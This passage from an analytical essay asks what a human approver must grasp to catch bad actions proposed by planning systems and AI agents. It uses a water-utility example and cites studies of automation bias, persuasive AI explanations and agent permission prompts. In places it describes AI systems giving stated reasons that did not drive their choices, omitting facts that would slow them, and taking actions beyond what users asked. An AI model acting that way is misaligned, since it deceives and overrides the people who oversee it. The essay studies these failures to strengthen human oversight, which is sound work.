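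All three of Millum and Bromwich's conditions still apply after this change. An approver has to know that she is approving. Millum and Bromwich complain that consent forms look so much like a website's terms and conditions that people sign them without looking at them closely. Similarly, if a planning system's requests looked like routine notices, a manager who clicked "OK" to clear one from her screen would not have approved anything. An approver also has to know that others will take her yes as a judgement. If she thinks the engineers have already decided and she is only recording their decision, she isn't making a judgement.

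She must also know how to refuse. Suppose the utility changed its rules so that a request went through unless somebody objected within ten minutes. If a manager ignored a request because she thought silence would block it, she would have let the closure happen without approving it.

Petra must also know what she is approving. Suppose a contractor asks to "take pipe A out of service". Petra thinks he will shut a valve, which somebody could reopen within the hour if pressure fell. He means to cut out a section of the pipe, which nobody could then use until he had fitted a new section. If she says yes, they still haven't agreed on anything, like Vincent and his doctor in the last row of the table.

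This condition is stricter for Petra than for Vincent in one respect. If Vincent takes "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has permitted the gun needle without thinking of it, because he may give a broad permission over his own arm. But if Petra never considered cutting the pipe, her yes isn't a judgement about it, even if she took "out of service" to cover anything the contractor needs to do. Cameron can agree to a surprise from Taylor, which caused trouble for the description requirement. Surprises cause no trouble here, because no manager can approve one for the district. Petra could let a crew do whatever repairs it thought best, but then she would be judging the crew rather than the repairs.

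These three conditions are not enough for approval. On Millum and Bromwich's account, much of a patient's protection comes from the honesty of the person asking. Honesty matters for approval too, since a contractor who knows that a heatwave is coming and keeps quiet has taken control of Petra's decision. But nobody expects a patient to find out about risks that her doctor has never heard of, while Petra can look up the weather forecast herself. Millum and Bromwich say that researchers have a duty to keep up with the known risks in their field for the sake of the people in their trials. Petra has a similar duty to the residents, because they depend on her even though she depends on the contractor for information, as a patient depends on her doctor.

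Patients can also rely on checks that other people have made. Gopal Sreenivasan argued that a person can validly consent to a trial without understanding its risks if independent reviewers have judged that it offers her more benefit than harm. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials meet this condition, because research usually adds scans, biopsies or blood tests that carry risks and don't benefit the patient. Even where Sreenivasan is right, the patient can do without understanding the risks only because someone else has examined them. At the utility, Petra may be the person others rely on to examine the risks.

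Sreenivasan also asked why consent given in ignorance should count for less than a refusal made in ignorance, which everyone accepts as valid. Bromwich answers that people have a right to be left alone. A patient who refuses an operation out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her by respecting her refusal. Unlike a patient, an approver such as Petra needs a reason to refuse. If she turns down the repair because she hasn't tried to understand it, and pipe A then bursts, her refusal has harmed the district.

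Philosophers have proposed further requirements for what a consenter must understand, and Dougherty's context requirement carries over most easily. He thinks the standard for valid consent should be high enough to protect people and low enough to let them do worthwhile things together. The residents likewise need protection from bad closures and someone to repair their pipes. If an approver had to know the main risks and benefits and the alternatives, Nora would fall well short. Petra knows the main risk and how much spare capacity there is, but the request didn't include alternatives, such as laying a temporary main first or waiting for a month when demand is lower. Her sum shows that the closure is safe but doesn't compare it with waiting. Knowing that it is safe may be enough if the utility is asking her only whether the taps will keep running, but she doesn't yet know enough to say whether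 the closure should go ahead.

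## What an approver must grasp to catch a bad action

On the minimal view of consent, a patient can give valid permission while knowing almost nothing about the risks, because the risks are hers to take. The residents need more than valid permission from Petra, because they rely on her to stop the closures that would leave them without water. She can do that reliably only if she is more likely to refuse a bad request than a good one.

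### Approval as a filter

Suppose the planning system sends the utility's managers 200 requests a year, and 10 of them are bad, meaning that a well-informed manager would refuse them. The bad share, r, is 5%. Let a be the chance that a manager approves a good request, and b the chance that she approves a bad one. The bad requests she approves then make up rb of all requests, and the good ones she approves make up (1 − r)a. So the bad share among the actions that go ahead is

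rb / (rb + (1 − r)a).

| How the manager decides | a | b | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Bad share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1 | 1 | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Approves most good requests and few bad ones | 0.9 | 0.2 | 171 | 2 | about 1.2% |

A manager who decides by tossing a coin refuses about a hundred requests a year and may look strict, but each closure she approves is as likely to be bad as if she had approved everything. Whenever a and b are equal, they cancel out and the formula gives r. She prevents five bad closures, but she also blocks 95 repairs that the district needed.

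To make the approved closures safer, she has to get b below a, and how far below depends on the stakes. A district might accept 2 bad closures among 173. If each bad closure could kill somebody, the utility might want at most one approved closure in a thousand to be bad. A manager who approved 90% of the good requests could then approve no more than about 1.7% of the bad ones.

A manager can approve bad actions less often than good ones by checking a claim in the request or by grasping the reasons for and against the action. A manager can also do this without any understanding, by following a reliable verdict from someone other than the proposer.

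### Somebody else's verdict

Suppose the utility buys a second program from another company. It shows a green light for 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones, and a red light for the rest. If Nora approves on green and refuses on red, her a is 0.9 and her b is 0.2, and the district gets two bad closures a year instead of ten. She has to know what the colours mean, but not that pipe B exists.

All 200 requests, including the 10 bad ones, contain the planning system's statement that the closure is safe, so the statement doesn't help Nora tell the bad requests from the good ones. The planning system is reliable enough that only 10 requests are bad, but Nora adds nothing to that reliability by believing the statement.

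The second program helps only if it doesn't repeat the planning system's mistakes. Suppose a faulty demand gauge causes 8 of the 10 bad requests, and the second program reads the same gauge. It will show green for those 8 and for about 0.4 of the other 2, so Nora will approve 8.4 bad closures in an average year. The bad share will be 4.7%, hardly better than if she approved everything. The company could still truthfully advertise that its program catches 80% of bad requests, if it had measured this at utilities with working gauges. Nora can't tell from the lights that both programs read the same gauge.

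### A claim that someone can check

A manager can check something in the request instead of following a verdict. The utility might tell its managers to ring the control room for the demand figure, and to refuse if it is well above the one in the request. This rule would have stopped the contractor who always wrote 80 on the nights when demand was actually above 100. A clerk could follow it without knowing why demand matters.

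In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, the computer scientist Lumbroso (2026) describes a program he maintains that frees disk space. He keeps written records of the reasons for its default settings, and one draft record recommended turning a setting off by default. Before anyone made the change, a collaborator looked at the code and found that the setting had been off since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation. The collaborator did not need a view on whether the setting should be off to find this out.

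Checking catches a bad request only if the request contains a false claim and someone checks that claim. A request can be entirely true and still be bad because of what it leaves out. Demand may be 80 and pipe B may carry 100, as the contractor wrote, but he may not have mentioned that he plans to close the valve in five seconds. To write a rule that catches this, someone at the utility would have to understand that the valve's closing speed matters. A clerk could then follow the rule without that understanding.

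### A heat wave

A heat wave arrives, and the control room circulates a forecast that demand will be 30% above normal for the rest of the week. The district will need 104 litres a second, and pipe B can still carry only 100. The planning system works from average demand, so its request to close pipe A still includes the statement that the closure is safe. The second program has an excellent record from two mild summers, but it also works from averages and shows green.

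All three managers have read the forecast. Nora has no reason to connect it with the closure, so she approves. Idris knows that the closure is supposed to be safe because pipe B can carry the load, so he may wonder whether it can carry 30% more. He can't answer that himself, but an engineer could in one sentence. If the question doesn't occur to him, he approves as well. Petra multiplies 80 by 1.3, gets 104, and refuses.

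The second program's b was 0.2 in the past, but it is 1 for requests like this one. A process is reliable only over some range of conditions, and this program's record doesn't cover heat waves. The utility could put a label on the screen, "Not valid above 30 degrees", and tell Nora to refuse whenever it applies, without teaching her anything about pipes. She would then get this closure right, but she would approve it again on a cool weekend when a festival brought 30% more people to the district. Petra would refuse both times, because she knows that the heat mattered only by raising demand.

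Petra's grasp has limits too. If the forecast had not reached her, she would have compared 80 with 100 and approved, though she at least knows to ask about demand. She would also do badly in a year when all the bad requests were bad because contractors meant to close valves too fast. Her grasp of capacity would not help her with any of those.

### Medicine without explanations

Whether to rely on tested performance or require reasons is an open question in medicine, where many of the most accurate programs for reading scans and predicting illness reach their results in ways nobody can follow. Some people think doctors should not rely on such programs. As London (2019) describes their view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the program, or the expert who uses it, should be able to justify each finding using the field's principles and a model of what causes what in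 the field.

London points out that medicine often fails this test even when no computer is involved. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without being sure how it works. They were justified because they had evidence that the drugs worked. London argues that when people know as little about causes as they often do in medicine, verifying that a program's results are accurate can matter more than explaining them.

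Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar position, which they call *computational reliabilism*. People may trust a program's results if a reliable process produces them. They can check the process's reliability by testing it, comparing it with what experts know, and looking at its past successes and failures. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* also appeals to reliability to explain when a physician's belief that a program is trustworthy is justified. Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy result doesn't by itself justify a physician in acting on it, since somebody still has to consider what it would be desirable to do. Petra might trust the engineers' figures completely and still have to decide whether it is fair to cut off forty households.

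Evidence also suggests that people overestimate their own understanding. Actuarial methods, which calculate predictions from past records, often do better than clinicians. According to London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, professionals nevertheless overestimate themselves and undervalue these methods.

This matters when a manager disagrees with a reliable verdict. Suppose that Petra, going by her own understanding, approves 80% of good requests and 40% of bad ones, while the second program still approves 90% and 20%. If she overrules the program whenever they disagree, about 2.6% of approved requests will be bad, compared with 1.2% if the program decided alone. Suppose instead that the utility requires both her yes and a green light, and that she and the program make their mistakes independently. Together they will approve 72% of good requests and 8% of bad ones,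 and about 0.6% of approved requests will be bad. But the utility will refuse about 53 good requests a year, compared with 19 if the program decided alone.

Defenders of reasons also have practical arguments. A system with excellent test results does no good if doctors ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one that they can't, and that this gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems.

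Some designers keep an accurate but opaque program and add a simpler one that approximates its answers in a form people can follow. Boris Babic and colleagues object that the opaque program remains the basis of the decision, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can give clinicians a better working understanding of the program, make clinician and program more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test whether explanations have these effects in practice.

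The argument from reliability is strong when today's case resembles the ones on which people tested the program, but a good test record doesn't show whether it does. A doctor who knows that a program was trained only on scans of adults can decline to use it on a child, even if she has no idea how it finds tumours. She needs some grasp of what the program's accuracy depends on, which is much less than an explanation of each result. Blackman, who reviews the arguments for and against requiring explanations, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all medical programs that lack explanations. If a person's review of the program's output makes the difference, that person has to be able to recognise cases where the program is likely to be unreliable.

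### When the answer would change

Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning that the approver would have said yes to any request. In the filter, this is a manager whose a and b are both 1. His example is programs that write software and ask a person to approve each command, when the person can't realistically work out its consequences in the time available. He objects to approving something when nobody could recover the grounds for it even if they tried, but an approver who has read the reasoning may properly reply with one word.

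He therefore proposes that every consequential choice that a person or program makes on someone else's behalf should come with a reversal condition that a third party can test. He argues that a reason for choosing one option over another also implies what would defeat the choice. If the utility should close pipe A tonight because pipe B has spare capacity, the case for closing A fails if B has none. When a record states no such condition and nobody can infer one from it, either the choice had no reason of its own or the person who made it isn't disclosing the reason.

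The condition is of little use without the rest of the decision, so Lumbroso's records have five parts. For the closure, the options might be to close pipe A tonight, to wait a month, or to lay a temporary main first. The recommendation is to close it tonight. The rationale is that pipe B can carry 100 litres a second and the district needs 80. The confidence is high, with some doubt about the weather. The last part is the condition, which Lumbroso calls the *falsifier*. Here, it is that the utility should wait if it expects demand to exceed 100 litres a second at any hour of the closure.

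People often use the last part to describe what would happen if the action were a mistake, instead of giving a reversal condition, which describes the circumstances that would make it a mistake. A manager who read "If this is wrong, the district will be without water for a day" would know to be careful about the closure but not what to look for. An audit of ten falsifiers from Lumbroso's own practice found this defect in all ten.

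But a person can state a reversal condition without understanding much. When Nora follows the second program, she can say that she would have refused if the light had been red. She is not a rubber stamp by Lumbroso's definition, and she does keep out most of the bad requests on ordinary nights. Her condition depends on the light, though, while Petra's depends on the water, so Nora's wasn't met during the heat wave, when the light stayed green.

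When nobody has to record a condition, the reasons for a decision can be lost, as Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of criminal sentencing in Virginia illustrates. Judges saw a risk tool's recommendation as a ticked box on a cover sheet, and could follow or ignore it without giving reasons as long as the sentence stayed within a range the guidelines allowed. Among defendants with the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants. Researchers could find the pattern only in the totals, because the records contained no reasons for the individual choices. Lumbroso accepts that the study doesn't show requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, since a judge could invent an acceptable reason afterward.

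### Running the choice again

The planning system could also invent a reason, so Lumbroso proposes a test in two parts. In the first, a person or AI model that was not involved in the decision gets only the record. The testers describe a change to the task, such as demand rising to 104, and ask this reader whether the choice would stand and what in the record supports the answer.

In the second part, the testers rerun the decision twice with the same version of the planning system and its original instructions, once unchanged and once with demand at 104. They withhold the record both times, then compare the two choices with the reader's prediction. They should also try a change that ought to make no difference, such as a different colour for the contractor's van.

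| What the reader predicts from the record | What the system does | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice changes | It changes | The record gave a condition that the system's choice responds to |
| The choice changes | It stays the same | Someone invented the condition, or the system was right to ignore it |
| The choice stays the same | It changes | The record left out a ground, the rerun lacked some context, or the system is erratic |
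| The choice stays the same | It stays the same | The choice is stable |

The reader's prediction alone would be easy to game, because a system could learn to produce convincing records that don't describe what it does. The rerun is harder to game because the testers choose the change after the system has produced the record. A mismatch is still only a reason to investigate. The testers also have to use the same version of the system, since rerunning a different one would show the grounds for that version's choices instead, and they have to repeat the runs if the system's choices vary.

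Lumbroso hasn't yet run the test on any of his cases. His positive examples come mainly from his own projects, and he concedes that a skilled person might have got good results without his method. He has more than a thousand records from about seventy projects that he could try it on.

Even a perfect score would not have helped in the heat wave. If the testers had put demand at 104 in the instructions, the planning system might well have chosen to wait, as its record predicted. But during the real heat wave nobody gave it that figure, and it went on using 80. Lumbroso grants that agreement between record and rerun shows only that the record predicts the choice, not that the record is true.

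### Stated reasons and real ones

A more basic objection is that a system's stated reasons may not have produced its choice. Lumbroso calls this the strongest live objection to any proposal like his, and cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which language models' explanations left out features of the question that had driven their answers. He replies that his test checks only whether the record predicts what the system does, not what went on inside it.

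How much the objection matters to Petra depends on what she wants the reasons for. Suppose the planning system ranks plans by how many repairs they complete in a month and picked tonight on that basis, but cited pipe B's spare capacity in its request. The spare capacity is still what makes the closure safe, if it is safe. Petra can check the capacity against the forecast and approve with good reason, however the system chose tonight.

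Petra does have to watch for what the request leaves out. A system that ranks plans in this way has no reason to include facts that would slow it down, so it might cite the spare capacity and omit the dialysis patient on the next street. The rerun could show her what kind of omission to look for. If the testers added a quicker repair that the crew could do tonight instead, and the system dropped pipe A, they would know that something other than pipe B's capacity was driving its choice.

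### Knowing enough to intervene

Grasping the reasons is only part of preventing harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of overseeing AI systems and list four conditions for doing it well. The overseer must have the power to make a difference, which she lacks if the stop button is broken. She must have enough self-control to act, which she may lose if dull work makes her mind wander. She must want to reduce the risk, unlike a racist who oversees a university's admissions program and uses the position to mark down applicants. She must also have *epistemic access*, which they define as sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.

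By this they mean that she knows what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. She can be ignorant of some things if she knows enough to achieve her purpose. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough, because they think it varies with the context. For an approver, one answer based on the filter is that she knows enough if her b is far enough below her a for the stakes. By that standard, Nora may know enough with her green light on ordinary nights, though she would have trouble answering most of the questions on the list.

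Sterz and colleagues also describe how good systems make overseers worse through *automation bias*, the habit of using a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It is especially likely when the machine works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. Suppose the planning system improves until only 2 of its 200 requests are bad, and the managers stop reading them and approve everything. The district gets two bad closures a year, the same number as when 10 requests were bad and the managers caught eight.

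*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions. It argues that an overseer must be able both to recognise when she needs to intervene and to carry out the intervention. It distinguishes three tasks she might have, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, she takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when the planning system reports that it can't calculate tonight's demand. In *error detection*, she has to notice that a confident answer is wrong. In *synergy*, she relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, so that the two together can do better than either alone. Petra and the second program came close to synergy when the utility required both to agree, but as a result they refused many good requests.

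Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between the person who watches individual outputs and people who look at many of them over days or weeks. Someone at the utility could plot the planning system's figures against the meter readings and see them drift apart as the weather warmed, without understanding the water network. That person could tell the managers to distrust the demand figure before the first bad request arrived.

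A manager with many requests can't look closely at all of them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with a background in the subject to oversee a program that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many of them tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades, or to learn where the program was weak and look for mistakes there. Petra could also focus on borderline cases if requests came with their margins. A closure that leaves 60 litres a second to spare needs less of her time than one that leaves 5. But she has to know that a small margin makes a closure borderline.

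A person may also learn less about a situation if she can't affect it. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants in a simulated drone task who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash. It recommends that designers prioritize what overseers can know and do if they want them to prevent bad outcomes, and suggests that this may matter less when the aim is only to improve performance.

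### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority.

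*The article requires an approver to understand the system, but not the reasons for each action it proposes.* Suppose the utility trained Nora for a day. She would learn how to refuse an action, and that the planning system works from average demand, ignores the weather, and uses "safe" to mean only that the taps should keep running. She might then satisfy most of the article's demands without knowing what pipe B can carry. In the heat wave, she would rightly refuse to close pipe A. But she would also have to refuse every other closure that week, even of a pipe whose neighbour had three times the capacity it needed, because she couldn't tell which closures the heat made dangerous.

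Petra is in almost the opposite position. She understands how this closure depends on demand, but if nobody has told her where the figure of 80 comes from, she may trust it in weather when Nora would know not to. An approver with both kinds of understanding would catch more than either of them. Sterz and colleagues find a related gap in the article, which mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both.

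*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads the article as requiring an overseer with the preparation and the position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce risk. A person who approves every decision without real judgement doesn't meet that standard, even if the system can't proceed without her click. The paper also holds that such an overseer need not take part in every decision, so the duty manager's veto over each closure would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the role.

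Neither duty binds the utility yet. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by Annex I now start on 2 August 2028. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, so a planning system like the utility's might count. Until the rules apply, whether a human check has any substance depends mostly on the contract between the system's seller and its buyer.

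### A mentor who acts

Designers could also build an agent that turns to a person only when it is unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised version that would need far more computing power than any real agent could have. It starts with a list of theories about how the world works and updates their probabilities as it learns. If its designers set its pessimism to 95%, it takes the most probable theories until their combined probability exceeds 95%, then looks for the plan that does best under the least favourable of them. The agent may let a person, called the *mentor*, choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the plan would under that theory, or if every plan might turn out to be worthless.

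Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. They also prove that, for almost any event that has never happened before, a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This includes events that the designers couldn't have described.

Cohen and Hutter assume very little about what the mentor knows in these proofs. The mentor's way of choosing actions only has to be among the possibilities that the agent considers from the start. The mentor doesn't have to understand the agent, explain anything or even choose well. But the safety result covers only the actions that the agent chooses. If the agent hands control to the mentor and the mentor then causes a disaster, the theorem still holds. To conclude that there will probably be no disaster at all, Cohen and Hutter also have to assume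 that the mentor can be trusted not to cause one.

The mentor also never approves anything. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one so complicated that the mentor would never stumble into it. Suppose a manager has shut down part of the network every winter for twenty years by closing twelve valves in the same order. There are about 479 million possible orders, and some of them might burst a main. He has never caused a burst, because he has never tried another order. If a planning system proposed a new order that saved an hour, his twenty years of experience would do little to help him decide whether to approve it. Knowing one safe order is enough for him to do the job himself, but to approve a new one he must be able to tell whether an order he would never have thought of is safe.

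This matters more because the agent hands over to the mentor when it is unsure, which is likely to happen in circumstances it hasn't met before, such as the first real heat wave. If the mentor is a manager whose record comes from ordinary summers, the utility can learn as little about the heat wave from that record as it could from the green light's.

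## How to tell whether an approver has understood

A utility that wants to know whether its managers could handle a heat wave has to find out before one comes. Asking them whether they understand the closures they approve would be easiest, but Idris would probably say yes and mean it, because his one sentence about pipe B left him feeling that he understood.

Hempel and de Regt both warned against relying on that feeling, and the philosopher J. D. Trout has suggested that it comes from two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was bound to turn out that way, so the explanation they hear seems obviously right. If Idris had read that the closure was safe because demand falls at night, he might have found that just as obvious. Psychologists are prone to this too. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a paper about their own theories,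 uses the term "folk understanding bias" for the sensation of having understood something complicated after hearing a simple explanation of it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how much people overrate their understanding of everyday things. They used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated themselves again and gave lower ratings than they had before trying to explain the items.

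Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People were most overconfident about how causes produce effects, which is the kind of thing an approver has to grasp. They overrated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that they weren't simply marking themselves down after a difficult writing task. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in adults, including experts.

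One reason may be that people answer an easier question than the one they heard. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts interact. Everyday English adds to the confusion, since someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone. People claim less understanding when the question is about the mechanism, as the paper's title indicates. A manager who has handled two hundred closures knows which screen to open, who to call and how to refuse. If the utility asks whether he understands closures, he can sincerely say yes without having thought about what pipe B can carry.

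Another reason may be that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests this, and predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. A duty manager who has a planning system in front of her all night may feel she knows what she could look up in it.

### What an explanation does to the person judging it

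Idris's feeling of understanding came from an explanation. People who build AI systems often add explanations to help users judge the systems' advice, and over the past few years researchers have tested whether the explanations help.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people answer law-school admission questions and judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the results people and the model achieved together. Lumbroso comments that the explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

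Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs meant to make people think for themselves. In one, participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. The designs, tested on 199 people, reduced over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) concludes more generally that what users enjoy can differ from what helps them rely on advice appropriately.

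The form of the explanation also matters. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which non-experts worked with simple AI models on two tasks, one using tables of facts about people and the other using short biographies. Some participants saw which features had counted most in the model's prediction, and others saw similar cases from the past. Only the examples improved overall performance, and in the first task people who saw the features did worse than the control group. Lumbroso's explanation is that readers can reason from an example but have nothing to check in a list of features. Petra could reason better from last July's closure, when demand was 90 and the taps kept running, than from a bar chart showing that the planning system gave demand a weight of 0.6.

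Those experiments used small, specialised models. Today's language models write fluent defences of whatever answers they have given. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each chatbot answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

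Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and again half of the AI's answers were wrong. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly could not have solved the problems. Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates on the way to an answer. Others saw an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

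| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kim and colleagues* | | | |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |
| *Palod and colleagues* | | | |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47% |
| A reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 42% |
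| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 41% |

The first two columns of figures are the *a* and *b* of an approver's filter. In both experiments, a one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more, so a slightly smaller share of what they accepted was wrong. The usual summary that explanations make people gullible is therefore incomplete. The change might be an improvement for a shop that loses money whenever it turns down a good order, but not for a utility whose bad closures could kill somebody.

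With the links, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some who did click changed their answer when the source contradicted the chatbot, and others treated a missing link as a warning.

Palod and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a reasoning trace, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing people arguments on both sides looks promising, because only the group that saw them and the group that saw a summary of the trace accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone. But the difference was about seven judgements in a hundred, which chance could easily produce with groups of 25.

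Kim and colleagues also found that participants were likely to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the time when the chatbot gave a bare wrong answer, but only 28% of the time when the wrong answer came with an explanation. For an approver, this is more worrying than the results in either column. Petra avoids bad closures largely by asking for figures that nobody has sent her, and she may not ask if she has already read a satisfying explanation.

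Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Most people did not compare the two numbers, though doing so takes roughly what Petra does with 80 and 100.

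Recent results are mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. People who also saw explanations relied on it more overall, but they were no more accurate and were less able to tell good predictions from bad.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a contrary result. On law-school admission questions, explanations from a language model raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong predictions that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

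A likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check some explanations and not others. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. A law-school question contains everything a reader needs to test the reasoning, but nobody can work out from a paragraph how much water is in a human lung. This can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used law-school questions and found no such benefit. The quality of the explanations probably matters too. Even in the best condition, people left more than half of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

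### How people answer an AI agent's requests

An *AI agent* is a program that carries out tasks for someone by choosing and taking actions itself. Many agents ask for permission as they work, which has produced a lot of data on approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software on the user's computer, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

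Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners what they do when such a request appears. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeats the purpose of the tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

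In the same survey, 73% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour. Almost half of the interviewees, who had half an hour or more to talk about it, said they understood it only partly or not at all. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect such a gap from the illusion of explanatory depth. Several interviewees knew what the agent had produced but had little idea how it decided what to do or when to ask.

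Reading a request carefully doesn't help if it leaves out information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled people's files. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, and in 31, the request did not contain enough information to judge. For example, a user may see a short command that runs a set-up script, and approving it also approves whatever code is inside the script. Like the manager who agreed to take pipe A "out of service", that user can't tell from the request what they are approving.

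People do better when a request describes consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action let through 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that it didn't. Of these participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

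If 5% of an assistant's actions were overreach, people who judged like these participants would cut the share to about 2% of the actions that went ahead, which is a real improvement on approving everything. But not every overreach was a mistake, since a participant might have been glad to get the airport lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

Another group in the experiment wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for most of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Participants in every group, including the one that let the most overreach through, reported feeling in control.

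### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. It may be, but a user with perfect judgement could have the same rate, because it doesn't show which requests were refused. Suppose two users each answer 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and each approves 970. One approves all 10 dangerous requests and refuses 30 harmless ones for no good reason. The other refuses the 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones.

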